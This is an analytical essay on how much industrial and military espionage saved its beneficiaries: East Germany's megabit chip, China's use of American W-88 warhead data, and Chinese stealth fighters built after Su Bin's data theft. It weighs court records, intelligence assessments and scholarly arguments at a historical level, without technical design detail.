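In 1977 the ruling party's Central Committee learned that East Germany was up to nine years behind the world's best in microelectronics. East Germany then turned to industrial espionage and put billions into research (Marotz, 2021, *GDR 1 megabit memory chip*). The most ambitious product was the U61000, a memory chip that stored just over a million bits, or about 35 typewritten pages. The government commissioned it in 1986 from the microelectronics research centre in Dresden, which worked with Carl Zeiss Jena, a maker of optical and precision instruments.

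Carl Zeiss Jena was a good customer of the Stasi, which had set up a branch office inside the firm. Between 1977 and 1989 it received material worth more than 8 million West German marks. The draft quotes the historian Kristie Macrakis, who followed the firm's request for the megabit chip through the register:

- On 27 November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann applied on the firm's behalf for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip.
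- On 27 May 1988, an informant code-named Zelter delivered information on making highly integrated circuits.
- On 22 June 1988, Zelter delivered a sample of a memory chip.
- On 3 September 1988, a source code-named Joker obtained "the technology for the 1-megabit chip".

On 12 September 1988 the developers presented their chip to Erich Honecker, the East German leader. Park (2019), in *Made in GDR*, describes how metres of paper printed with a diagram of the first one-megabit chip in the Eastern bloc were unrolled for the occasion. The Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C* records that some of the staff had swapped the original chip for a similar part shortly before the handover, and that one of them kept the original.

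Joker's material arrived nine days before the ceremony, too late to have helped with the chip on display. Zelter's came about three months before, which gave the engineers time to compare their work with a Western sample but hardly enough to design a chip from it. Earlier deliveries may have helped more. East German engineers had been taking Western computers apart since the 1960s, and the Stasi had informants inside Western electronics firms, including one at Texas Instruments. Still, the recorded deliveries are poor evidence that theft produced the 1988 sample, though they would have been more useful for setting up production.

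The project failed at production. The Dresden centre made the chip only in small quantities, and each one would have cost about 100 times as much as its Western counterpart, which had already been in mass production for two years. The lag seems to have shrunk from nine years to two only because the comparison sets an East German sample against Western mass production.

A cost difference of that size is possible even with a good design. Factories make many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, and the yield is the share of those chips that work. In an invented example, a wafer costs 1,000 marks to process and holds 100 chips. At a yield of 50 per cent, each working chip costs 20 marks. At 1 per cent, it costs 1,000 marks, fifty times as much. A small production run raises the cost further, because the cost of the factory is spread over fewer chips. Engineers can measure a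 stolen sample, but they cannot learn from it how its makers raised the yield.

Park traces the hundreds of technology firms now between Dresden and Chemnitz, an area known as Silicon Saxony, to the party leadership's 1986 decision to promote microelectronics. If he is right, much of the benefit from the spending came after East Germany had ceased to exist.

### An average gain and a failed chip

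Macrakis has long argued that East German industrial espionage ultimately failed, yet she welcomed the statistical study. Georgia Tech, her university, quoted her as saying that it "basically quantified" her own findings. In her account, espionage worked well for polyurethane and for IBM's 1960s mainframe, but stalled when East Germany turned to advanced computing and the memory chip. The two economists judge the programme a success overall. Both views can be right, because the economists' estimate averages over sixteen industries, most of which were not trying to make anything as difficult as a memory chip. East German output of polyester fibre and silk, for example, rose along with the flow of stolen information about them.

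The estimate also compares East Germany with how it would have done without espionage. In the draft's simulation for the electronics industry, West German productivity was 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Without espionage, the 1989 ratio would have been 6.6. The industry received two thirds of the stolen information and benefited from it, but still fell further behind. Similarly, copying for the ES computers may have kept the Soviet lag from growing but did not reduce it.

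Even that estimate of the benefit may be too high. The simulation assumes that a given amount of information relative to output had the same effect in every industry. But the draft's other results show little effect in the industries furthest behind, and electronics had one of the widest gaps.

The deliveries for the megabit chip also came too late to affect the main result. The draft has 240 observations, one for each of sixteen industries in each starting year from 1972 to 1986. Each observation links the information delivered in the previous three years to productivity in the next three. The last deliveries it covers are therefore those of 1984 to 1986, which excludes everything that Zelter and Joker supplied for the chip in 1988.

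### Costs and gains outside the estimate

The study estimates the total return at roughly 10 billion euros a year, according to the American Economic Association. This is far more than the Stasi claimed. Horst Vogel, the long-serving head of its science and technology section, put the benefits at about 300 million East German marks a year in the 1970s and more than 1.5 billion at the end of the 1980s. The Stasi may have counted only benefits it could trace to particular documents, while the regression also captures indirect ones. Still, a spy service would normally be expected to give the higher figure, so the difference is another reason to think the statistical estimate could be too high.

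ITIF (2020), an American technology-policy institute, cited an earlier version of the study to report that a spying programme costing 11 million euros had created 5.8 billion euros, a return of more than 500 to 1. The 11 million appears to be the yearly operating budget of the whole foreign intelligence service, which its last head told a parliamentary committee was 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. If the spying had actually cost ten times as much, the return would still have been about 50 to 1.

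The 500 to 1 ratio also omits a larger cost, that of absorbing the technology. It excludes the billions spent on microelectronics, for example, and the cost of evading the embargo, including whatever East Germany paid middlemen for goods it could not buy openly. Some of this spending does reduce the estimated gain, because TFP accounts for the extra workers and machines an industry used, but research budgets and smuggling costs mostly do not.

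The sixteen industries also leave out the armed forces and aerospace, so the results capture little of the value of stolen weapons research.

The embargo may also have made spying unusually worthwhile, since East Germany could not buy much of what it stole. The draft tested a version of this idea and found that stolen information was no more useful in industries with less access to imports. One explanation is that stolen know-how and imported equipment worked best together. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists the embargo, the planned economy and later changes in spying methods as reasons to be careful about applying the result elsewhere.

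The draft found that East German espionage had no measurable effect on West German productivity or patents, probably because the two countries' firms seldom competed for the same customers. Firms in open markets can lose a great deal. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied 164 publicly known cases involving American firms, with China as the beneficiary in 80 per cent of them. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40 per cent within five years, while firms where attempted theft had failed showed no such decline. But Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that Chinese exporters increased their share of the world market in the affected industries. A victim's losses therefore don't reliably indicate how much the follower gained.

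## American warhead data in the Chinese nuclear programme

In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that China had saved years of work by stealing secrets about America's most advanced nuclear warheads. American intelligence agencies and several weapons scientists looked at much of the same evidence and claimed far less. The dispute centred on the W-88, a small but powerful warhead on the missiles of American Trident submarines. The savings are harder to estimate here than in Glitz and Meyersson's study of sixteen East German industries, because there is only one programme and most of it is secret.

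### Why a smaller warhead matters

A missile can lift only a limited weight. If its warheads are lighter, it can carry several and send each to a different target, or carry one and fly further. A small warhead also fits on a small missile, which a truck or a submarine can carry.

In the late 1990s China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, all of them large DF-5s. *Cox Report and the Threat from China* (Cirincione, 1999) says they were kept unfuelled in silos and caves, with their warheads, of four to five megatons each, stored separately. An enemy might have destroyed the missiles before China could launch any. Mobile missiles are harder to find, but they could not carry such large warheads.

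### The last tests before the ban

China exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967. In *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads* (1999), the physicist Richard Garwin counts 45 Chinese tests, the last in July 1996, and 1,030 American ones, though a recent history lists 46 Chinese tests. Later in 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions.

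Computer models only approximate a nuclear explosion, so designers have to correct them with test results. A state that is about to stop testing must therefore choose its last tests carefully, and knowing what has already worked for another state helps it choose.

In an invented example, a programme can run eight more tests before testing stops. It has five possible approaches to a smaller warhead, only one of which will work, and needs three tests to judge each. It can therefore examine only two, which gives it a 40 per cent chance of finding the right one. If a stolen paper identifies the approach that the leader has proved, the programme can confirm it with three tests and use the other five for improvements. Without the paper, it may never get the warhead, so T_own in the formula S = T_own − T_copy has no definite length.

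The same stolen document would be much less useful after the test ban than before it, because the follower could not test whether its own version worked. Garwin thought partial design information and computer codes would not be enough to put a new warhead into service without tests.

### The document that reached the CIA

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1977 | China begins work on a neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation |
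| Late 1970s | Suspected theft of data on the W-70, an American neutron warhead |
| 1984–92 | Period in which the House committee placed the W-88 theft |
| 1988 | China tests a neutron bomb; date on the document listing American warheads |
| 1992–96 | China tests smaller warheads |
| 1995 | The document reaches the CIA |
| July 1996 | Last announced Chinese test |
| 1999 | First test of the DF-31, a mobile long-range missile |

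The tests that began in 1992 made some American analysts suspect that China had obtained American designs. In 1995 a Chinese visitor brought secret Chinese papers to an American office in Asia, which the encyclopedia article *Cox Report* identifies as the American Institute in Taiwan. One paper, dated 1988, listed the characteristics of several American warheads. Most of this information was public, but Cirincione reports that one measurement of the W-88 was still secret. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the visitor, and nobody has explained why.

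If the date is genuine, someone in China had a secret American figure by 1988. The paper does not show where the figure came from or whether warhead designers used it. A group of Los Alamos scientists later re-examined the visitor's documents. They concluded that the documents were specifications for the makers of re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere, and that the supposed secrets were "fairly basic". Chinese intelligence may also have chosen the documents for their effect on the Americans.

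Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, of passing information to China, but years of investigation failed to connect him to any espionage. He pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted data, and the judge apologised to him for the government's unfair treatment of him. Nobody has been convicted of giving China the W-88 data. Some secrets did leave the laboratories, however. Peter Lee, a physicist, pleaded guilty in 1997 to telling Chinese scientists about classified laser research during a visit in 1985.

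### The Cox Committee's case

The House set up its committee in June 1998, under the Republican Christopher Cox, to investigate launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets. It turned to nuclear espionage only on 21 October and finished taking evidence on 15 November. Cirincione, a former congressional staff member, says it heard just three witnesses on nuclear espionage. All nine members, from both parties, approved the report, and a public version appeared in May 1999.

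The committee said that the stolen secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own" and saved it years of effort. Apart from the 1995 document, its main argument was that China had conducted too few tests to have developed advanced warheads alone. But China had gone from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months, with very few tests. Followers can often manage with fewer experiments than leaders, so the small number of tests is weak evidence of theft.

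John Spratt, a Democratic member who had approved the report, soon distanced himself from parts of it. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* quotes him calling the "on a par" claim "a reach". The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* gives his reasons. The only design data known to be lost concerned the W-70 and the W-88, although the report gave the impression that China had designs for all the most advanced warheads. The W-88 also has several thousand parts, so a full set of blueprints would be enormous, and most experts doubted that China had obtained one.

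### The intelligence agencies' assessment

Seven U.S. intelligence agencies published a more cautious judgement in April 1999, a month before the public version of the Cox report. According to their *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, classified information obtained by espionage "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons. China had at least basic design information on several American re-entry vehicles, including the W-88's. The agencies did not know whether China had blueprints, but thought it had more likely used American information to inform its own designs than to replicate American ones.

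China had also learned from conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified papers and its own research, and the agencies could not determine how much each source had contributed. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds China Pilfered U.S. Nuclear Secrets* reported that a senior official said they could not tell how much China had got from espionage or how important it was.

The Damage Assessment Review Panel, six outside experts led by Admiral David Jeremiah, reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. The panel added that China still had "major gaps" in its weapons programme. It also said that American research had generally kept the United States ahead of countries that used its secrets, but that cuts in research were making the loss of secrets more serious.

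### The Stanford critique

In December 1999 four specialists working with Stanford University published a longer reply to the Cox report. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) found no evidence that theft had saved China "years", and noted that the intelligence agencies had not confirmed this claim. They wrote that the public Cox report traced no Chinese warhead to an American source and, beyond theft, did not consider how else China could have made progress. They also disputed the claim that Chinese weapons were "on a par" with American ones. Chinese weapons were considerably less advanced by almost every available measure, and the W-88 design was itself about thirty years old.

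The critics also found clear mistakes in the Cox report. For example, it said that the United States had never deployed a neutron weapon, when it had deployed three kinds. But the critics accepted that some of the evidence might still be secret.

Their argument about testing is less convincing. They thought it extremely unlikely that China could use stolen information to develop new warheads without nuclear tests, or that the DF-31 would carry a new, untested warhead. This is reasonable for information that arrived after Chinese testing ended in July 1996. But the W-88 figure was in China by 1988, if the document's date is right, and China then tested smaller warheads for several years. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the tests of the 1990s contributed to the warhead now on DF-31-type missiles. The end of testing therefore does not rule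 out a contribution from espionage.

The timing of the Chinese designs is a better objection. Hui Zhang's reconstruction of the programme from Chinese sources, *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025), shows that Chinese scientists had mastered one of the main ideas behind smaller warheads years before they could have stolen it from the United States. They had also used news reports to settle their approach to the neutron bomb by 1978. Zhang concludes that public information cannot show which ideas, if any, came from espionage, but that Chinese experts had to do most of the calculations and engineering themselves.

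Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, interprets Zhang's findings differently. He thinks two Chinese warheads resemble American ones so closely that they could be Chinese versions, adapted to local needs. But Hu Side, a director of the Chinese weapons laboratory, said the design the laboratory had chosen was the only logical way to make a warhead narrow enough. As with the Tu-144 and Concorde, resemblance alone does not show whether the design was copied.

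None of these people is neutral. Hu was defending his laboratory's achievement, and Schneider has argued that the United States should resume testing. Several of the Stanford group had worked for the American weapons laboratories that the Cox report criticised. The intelligence agencies' assessment seems the most reliable, partly because a panel of outsiders checked it and partly because the agencies admitted how much they did not know.

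### Knowing which paths to avoid

The agencies thought espionage had helped China concentrate on the most important lines of work and avoid less promising designs. Such information is easy to absorb, because a competent designer can use a report that an approach has failed as soon as they read it.

The designers do have to be competent, and China's were. The Soviet Union had ended its help in 1959. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) argues that losing this help put the programme on a successful course that it would otherwise have been unlikely to take. He believes that the usual American story of theft underestimates China's capacity for innovation. As a former director of Los Alamos, he has some interest in saying so, but China's rapid progress to a hydrogen bomb supports him.

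Guidance that helps designers avoid dead ends leaves little trace in the finished weapon, although a copied part may show up there. The agencies' judgement is therefore hard to test, and it could be right even if no Chinese warhead contains an American component.

Some of the guidance was also publicly available. Garwin gives the W-88's outer dimensions and explosive power from unclassified sources, and anyone could know that the United States had made small warheads work. Hu said the main secret America gave away was that atomic and thermonuclear weapons worked at all.

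A leader's design choices can also be wrong for a follower. The W-88 sits in a very narrow re-entry vehicle, mainly so that it is accurate enough to hit missile silos, and this makes the warhead harder to design. China wanted to be able to retaliate against cities, which takes much less accuracy. Garwin thought China would not reproduce the W-88 even if it had every detail. He added that supporting equipment such as electronics might be a greater obstacle than the nuclear parts.

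Even if China stole W-70 data in the late 1970s, it took eleven years from starting work on a neutron bomb to testing one in 1988, and it never deployed the weapon. According to NDU Press (2015), some of the scientists had argued at the outset that the project was unnecessary and would disrupt more important work on smaller warheads. The scientists eventually combined the two lines of research to master the principles common to both, so the neutron bomb work may have helped with later weapons.

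### How much time China saved

No source, including the intelligence agencies, gives a figure for how much time or money the American data saved China. The Cox Committee described the saving as "years" but conceded that the acceleration was hard to assess "because so much is unknown".

Any time that espionage saved on the DF-31's warhead would have mattered only if the warhead would otherwise have been tested after the test ban. Schneider, summarising Zhang, dates the warhead's test to 1992. The missile was first tested in 1999, so the warhead was ready at least seven years before China could have deployed it. If espionage saved three years, the test would otherwise have taken place in 1995, still before the ban and well before the missile was ready, so the saving would not have given China a working weapon any sooner. If espionage saved five years, the test would otherwise have fallen in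 1997, and China would have had to postpone the end of testing, do without that warhead, or deploy it untested.

China developed a second, even smaller warhead between 1992 and 1996, with less room for delay. A setback of even a year might have left it unfinished when testing ended. If stolen information made a decisive difference anywhere, it was probably here, but nobody has shown that it did.

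This reasoning assumes that China stopped testing in 1996. In February 2026 the United States accused it of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, an accusation China's ambassador called "completely groundless". Schneider believes that covert tests have allowed China to keep improving its warheads, with help from what it learned through espionage. If he is right, missing the 1996 deadline would have set China back less.

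### What set the pace of the build-up

China was slow to deploy new weapons, wherever the designs came from. In April 1999, eleven years after the date on the document, the intelligence agencies found that the Chinese collection effort had not led to the deployment of any new nuclear weapon. Even the Cox Committee expected the DF-31 no earlier than 2002, fourteen years after that date. In 2015, 27 years after it, the US Defense Department reported that some DF-5s carried several warheads. According to the agencies, China had been technically able to do this for many years before 1999 and had chosen not to.

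The large increase in China's warhead numbers came later still. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026) cites American government estimates of about 200 warheads in 2019 and 600 by 2025. Kristensen and colleagues put the total at about 620 in 2026.

Much of the recent growth depends on missiles and silos. China has built three large silo fields, and *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's estimate that more than 100 of the silos probably contain missiles. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the official warhead total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to these silos.

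Supplies of plutonium and enriched uranium may limit further growth in China's arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues think that existing stocks could support about 1,000 warheads by 2030, but that adding another 1,000 by 2035 would require new production. China made little or no plutonium for weapons after the early 1990s, and outside experts disagree about whether its new civilian reactors will supply more. The size of the existing stocks is also disputed, and Schneider cites a 2019 estimate that they were enough for 3,878 warheads.

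Political decisions explain the timing better than any of these shortages. Mao Zedong saw no point in a poor country competing with the superpowers in numbers. Deng Xiaoping put economic growth first and told the military in 1985 to be patient. His government did not provide enough money for the DF-5 to reach the United States reliably. Xi Jinping wants a much stronger force and has a far richer economy to pay for it. American forecasters have often misjudged such choices. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s.

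## Stolen American aircraft data and Chinese fighter jets

American prosecutors have proved that a Chinese businessman helped hackers steal files on the F-22 and F-35, two American stealth fighters. Stealth aircraft are hard to detect because their shapes and materials reflect little radar energy. Many people regard China's own stealth fighters, the J-20 and the J-35, as copies of the American ones. However, the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons are so complex that stolen designs no longer help much. China's fighters are easier to study than its warheads, because they fly in public and observers can date their progress.

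### How Su Bin's group worked

Su Bin lived in Canada and owned Lode-Tech, a small firm that sold aircraft cable harnesses. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he admitted conspiring with two people in China from October 2008 to May 2014 to break into company computers and export military data. One of them got into a network and emailed Su lists of the files he could reach. Su chose which ones to steal, translated some of the stolen material into Chinese and helped write reports on its value.

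Su Bin highlighted 146 files and folders on one 1,467-page list, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). He also showed stolen files to experts in China, who told him that nobody there had seen such material before. Su's aviation training made him a better go-between than an ordinary intelligence officer, though he had never built a fighter.

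Canadian police arrested Su Bin in June 2014. In March 2016 he pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to one count of conspiracy. Prosecutors said his two partners were Chinese military officers. They asked for a sentence of 57 months, and his lawyers asked for 30. That July the judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

Claims about the case rest on evidence of very different quality:

| Claim | Evidence |
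|---|---|
| The group stole C-17 transport aircraft files from Boeing | Su's guilty plea |
| It obtained slides on the F-22's missile launcher and a test plan for the F-35 | Emails that Su admitted, and sworn statements by the engineers who wrote the originals |
| It took 65 gigabytes of C-17 data in 630,000 files | The hackers' own report |
| The C-17 files saved China much time and money | A statement by US Air Force investigators, without a figure |
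| The Chinese Y-20 transport and FC-31 fighter draw on the stolen data | Mainly their resemblance to the American aircraft |

### The F-22 and F-35 documents

In April 2010 one of the hackers sent Su pictures of a training presentation about the F-22's missile launcher. The launcher pushes missiles out of a bay inside the aircraft, so the fighter does not have to carry them under its wings, where they would reflect radar. Nicolas DeSimini, who wrote the presentation, told the court that a reader could reverse-engineer much of the launcher from it. But the presentation had more than 140 pages, and the FBI showed him only five images from Su's email.

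The F-35 document was a flight test plan. Su emailed a version partly in Chinese in May 2012. It set out the number of aircraft and flight hours the test programme would need, the components to be tested and the instruments to be used. John Korstian, the Lockheed Martin engineer responsible for the original, said it had taken 59,959 hours of work. At about 1,800 hours a year, that is about 33 person-years.

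This is one of the few figures in the case from the people who did the original work, but it measures what Lockheed Martin spent, not what China saved. Engineers would have to rewrite such a plan for a different aircraft and could not carry it out until they had built that aircraft. The plan would probably have been most useful as a checklist of tests that an experienced manufacturer considered necessary.

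The group seems to have taken much less data on the fighters than on the C-17. The Register's *Chinese hacker jailed for shipping aerospace secrets home* (2016) puts the F-22 data at 220 megabytes, about 0.3 per cent of the claimed C-17 total. A small file can still be valuable, but neither of the known fighter documents is a design for a whole aircraft.

### What the thieves claimed

The hackers' report compared the cost of their operation with the cost of developing the C-17. Weaver (2014), in *Chinese hacker nailed in theft from Boeing*, gives the cost of the operation as 2.7 million yuan, or about $400,000 at the time. According to Softpedia's *Two co-conspirators doing the hacking have not been identified*, the report put the aircraft's development at $3.4 billion. By these figures, the Americans spent about 8,500 times as much as the thieves. But the American money also paid for prototypes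 and tests, and the thieves' figure excludes everything China would have to spend to build an aircraft.

Su made large claims about the fighter data too, writing that the F-35 material would let China "catch up rapidly with U.S. levels", according to Defense News' *Chinese businessman pleads guilty of spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016). In a report on another American military programme, which the court papers call only Project A, he said the stolen data would speed up China's version. He had reason to exaggerate, because he wanted to sell the data and used the Project A report to ask for support to collect more. The FBI agent who wrote the original affidavit acknowledged that the hackers might have overstated their success.

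Su's customers may not have valued the data highly. Defense One's *US arrests Chinese aerospace exec in hacking conspiracy* (2014) quotes an email from Su complaining that a Chinese aircraft company was "too stingy". He told the court that he had earned nothing from the scheme. A low offer could mean that the company had little use for the data, or only that Su had few other buyers.

Prosecutors valued seven C-17 technical manuals at between $1.5 million and $1.9 million, based on the estimated cost of writing them. A defence expert who had not seen the manuals valued them at $742,000. The difference mattered because a loss above $1.5 million raised the recommended sentence. Neither figure measures how much China saved, and the seven manuals were a tiny part of what the group claimed to have taken.

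Kidwell, the historian of the Air Force office that helped investigate Su, writes in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* that the C-17 files, taken together, allowed China to reverse-engineer many components, but she does not name any. Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) reported no evidence that the files included classified information.

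### Resemblance and timing

According to AINonline's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016), Su's data helped China develop the Y-20, a transport much like the C-17, and the FC-31, a twin-engine fighter that looks like the F-35 and later became the J-35. The article adds that the FC-31's maker, Shenyang, had mostly built copies of Russian fighters until then.

The known documents arrived too late to explain the basic designs of the J-20 and FC-31. The J-20 first flew on 11 January 2011, nine months after Su received the launcher slides. The FC-31 first flew on 31 October 2012, just under six months after he emailed the F-35 test plan. The designers must have settled the shape of both aircraft before these documents arrived. The slides could still have influenced the J-20's weapons bay before production, and the test plan could have influenced later testing of either fighter.

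Judging by the timing, stolen data is more likely to have helped with the Y-20. The hackers said they got into Boeing's network in January 2010, three years before the Y-20's first flight. China had started the project several years before the break-in, so the files could have helped with detailed engineering but not with the decision to build such an aircraft.

*Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (Lewis, 2014) lists earlier thefts: part of an F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999, data hacked from an American stealth research facility in 2002, and F-35 technology taken from a contractor in 2007. Lewis, a specialist at a Washington research institute, told a commission of the US Congress that without this campaign China would probably have needed "years longer" to produce a stealth fighter. He did not explain how he reached this estimate, and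 he was urging Congress to act against Chinese espionage. But the thefts he lists fit the dates of the J-20 much better than Su's emails do.

### The argument from complexity

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that a follower could copy the leader's weapons cheaply and quickly around 1900, but cannot do so with today's most advanced weapons. This challenges a common assumption about copying, and the paper makes its case in four steps.

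First, weapons contain many more parts than they used to. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Every added part can interfere with others, so the number of possible problems grows much faster than the number of parts. 300 parts form about 45,000 possible pairs, and 300,000 parts form about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find out which ones do.

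Second, small faults can now disable the whole system. The growth in onboard software is one sign of how far the demands have risen. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, while the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Mauro Gilli said in an interview with the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady that tiny errors can cause disaster, such as impurities in a turbine blade or cooling holes of slightly the wrong diameter. Even a perfect part may corrode because of the metal next to it.

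An invented example shows why this is hard. Suppose a machine needs all of its 1,000 parts to work, and each part works 99.9 per cent of the time. The machine then works 37 per cent of the time. With 10,000 such parts, it would work about once in 22,000 attempts. To get back to 37 per cent, each part would have to work 99.99 per cent of the time. Real aircraft have backup systems, and many of their parts are not vital, but the quality required of each part still rises with the number of parts.

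Third, much of the knowledge needed to avoid these faults is tacit and spread across the many designers, engineers and skilled workers of a large organisation. Stolen designs may be out of date, leave out details or contain instructions that the thief cannot follow. They may not explain how to fit the systems together or produce the materials.

A follower needs an advanced arms industry before it can use what it copies or steals. By the time it has one, it has already done much of the work that copying was supposed to spare it. Gilli and Gilli conclude that the advantage of being a follower has "shrunk significantly". The summary accompanying their article makes the stronger claim that imitation "no longer saves time or money", but their argument supports only their own conclusion.

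### Germany's battleships and China's fighters

Gilli and Gilli compare the efforts of two rising powers, Germany and China, to match a leading power's weapons. Britain's battleship HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906 and made earlier battleships obsolete, largely because its main guns were all of the largest size, while earlier ships carried a mixture. Germany had its first comparable ship in service by October 1909, less than three years later. China was still struggling to match the F-22 when Gilli and Gilli wrote, more than a decade after the American fighter entered service.

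"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" uses China as its test case because copying should have been easy there. China had foreign investment and huge foreign trade, and it carried out more cyber espionage than any other country. The paper's reasoning is that if copying was still hard under those conditions, it should be hard for almost anyone.

The comparison has a weakness, however, because the two followers started from different positions. Germany in 1906 already had a strong steel industry and experience of building battleships, so it would have been quick even without copying. China in the 1990s was far behind in aircraft, so its longer delay reflects its starting point as well as the complexity of the F-22. Two cases are too few to separate these effects.

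Gilli and Gilli's conclusion that theft saves little also goes beyond their evidence. The net saving is T_own − T_copy, and complexity lengthens both. Suppose a follower in 1910 needed 5 years to develop a weapon alone and 3 with stolen plans, while a follower today needs 25 years alone and 20 with them. Copying has become much harder, and the share of time it saves has fallen from 40 to 20 per cent, but the saving has grown from 2 years to 5. To support their conclusion, Gilli and Gilli would need an estimate of how long China would have taken without theft, and their comparison does not provide one.

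### Objections and replies

One of the scholars they criticise, Michael Horowitz, had written that copying specific technologies is not difficult and that military technology could become increasingly "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal, which printed their letters and a reply from the two critics as *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). The disagreement is partly about which technologies to consider, because a weapon assembled from parts on the open market is easier to copy than one whose critical parts nobody will sell.

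Robert Farley made a related objection in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019). He accepted the argument for the most advanced weapons but pointed out that many weapons that spread between countries, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master. His objection narrows the theory, but the theory still applies to stealth fighters.

In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli answered Farley with the history of stealth. In 1962 a Soviet physicist published the theory of reducing radar reflections, and American engineering professors have published technical work on stealth since the 1980s. Russia and China examined the F-117 lost over Serbia, and China later stole more secrets. Yet Gilli and Gilli wrote that the United States was still unrivalled in stealth. The example is good evidence that knowing the principles is not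 enough. But the radar reflections of the J-20 and the F-22 are secret, so outsiders cannot check how large the American lead was.

Part of Lewis's testimony counts against their third step. Hackers can take whole databases that record an earlier weapons programme's design changes, test results and solutions to production problems. Such records are closer to experience than drawings are. Su highlighted at least 19 files with "test" or "testing" in their names. A record of a solved problem can save a competent team from having to solve it again, though it does not teach workers the skill that the solution requires. Lewis thought these databases became more valuable as China trained people who could understand them.

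The two authors told Gady that most of the resistance came from political scientists, who tend to think that a determined state will find a way. Engineers and managers in the defence industry largely agreed with the two authors. These engineers and managers know the work best, but they also have an interest in believing that their skills are hard to replace.

### Engines

Engines were the hardest part for China to master. A fighter uses a low-bypass turbofan, a jet engine that sends some of its air around the hot core. The gas entering the turbine is hot enough to melt the metal blades, so cooler air flows through tiny passages inside them and out over their surface to protect them. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal because boundaries between crystals are weak points at high temperature.

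A drawing can show the shape of the blade and perhaps its alloy, but not how to control the furnace, which defects to reject or why one batch fails after a hundred hours. Engineers learn much of this by making blades, running engines until they break and changing the process. Each round takes time, and espionage cannot shorten the tests a country must run on engines from its own factories.

China had aircraft, kits and training to work with, as well as drawings. It received its first Russian Su-27 fighters, with AL-31 engines, in 1992. Lewis describes a later licensing deal, worth about $2.5 billion, to assemble 200 Su-27s in China from kits. Halfway through, China revealed a fighter of its own that looked exactly like the Su-27, and Russia cancelled the licence. Chinese factories had thus learned to copy a modern airframe from sample aircraft and lawful training, but they continued to need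 Russian engines.

China began working on low-bypass turbofans in the 1980s. In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli said that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the previous decade, and that its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests for reasons its engineers could not find. He gave no source for the explosions, but the programme has clearly progressed slowly.

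American court cases suggest that someone in China wanted more help. Yu Long pleaded guilty to stealing documents about military programmes from United Technologies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Admits to Stealing Sensitive Military Program Documents From United Technologies*. The company then owned Pratt & Whitney, which makes the engines for the F-22 and F-35. Wenxia Man was convicted of conspiring to export complete fighter engines to China, according to the department's *California Woman Sentenced to 50 Months in Prison*. Her conviction does not show that any engine reached China, but it fits the idea that the buyer valued finished engines more than documents about them.

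Early versions of the J-20 flew with Russian engines from the AL-31 family, so the aircraft did not have to wait for a Chinese engine. The first FC-31 also used a Russian engine, the RD-93. These engines were less powerful than the designers wanted, but they allowed both aircraft to fly. Because Russia sold China the engines, any time that theft saved on the J-20's airframe could bring the fighter into service sooner, unlike in the earlier invented example, where a missing component cancelled all the time that stolen drawings had saved.

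### The record since 2018

| | F-22 | F-35 | J-20 | FC-31/J-35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | September 1997 | December 2006 | January 2011 | October 2012 |
| Entry into service | December 2005 | July 2015 | 2017 | About 2025 |
| First flight to service | 8 years | 8½ years | About 6 years | About 13 years |
| Number built | 195, the last in 2012 | More than 1,200 by late 2025 | Roughly 300 by 2025 (outside estimates) | Few by 2025 |

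The first-flight dates exclude the American demonstrators that flew earlier. China does not publish production totals, so outside analysts estimate them from serial numbers, photographs and the number of military units flying the aircraft. The J-20 figure could therefore be wrong by dozens.

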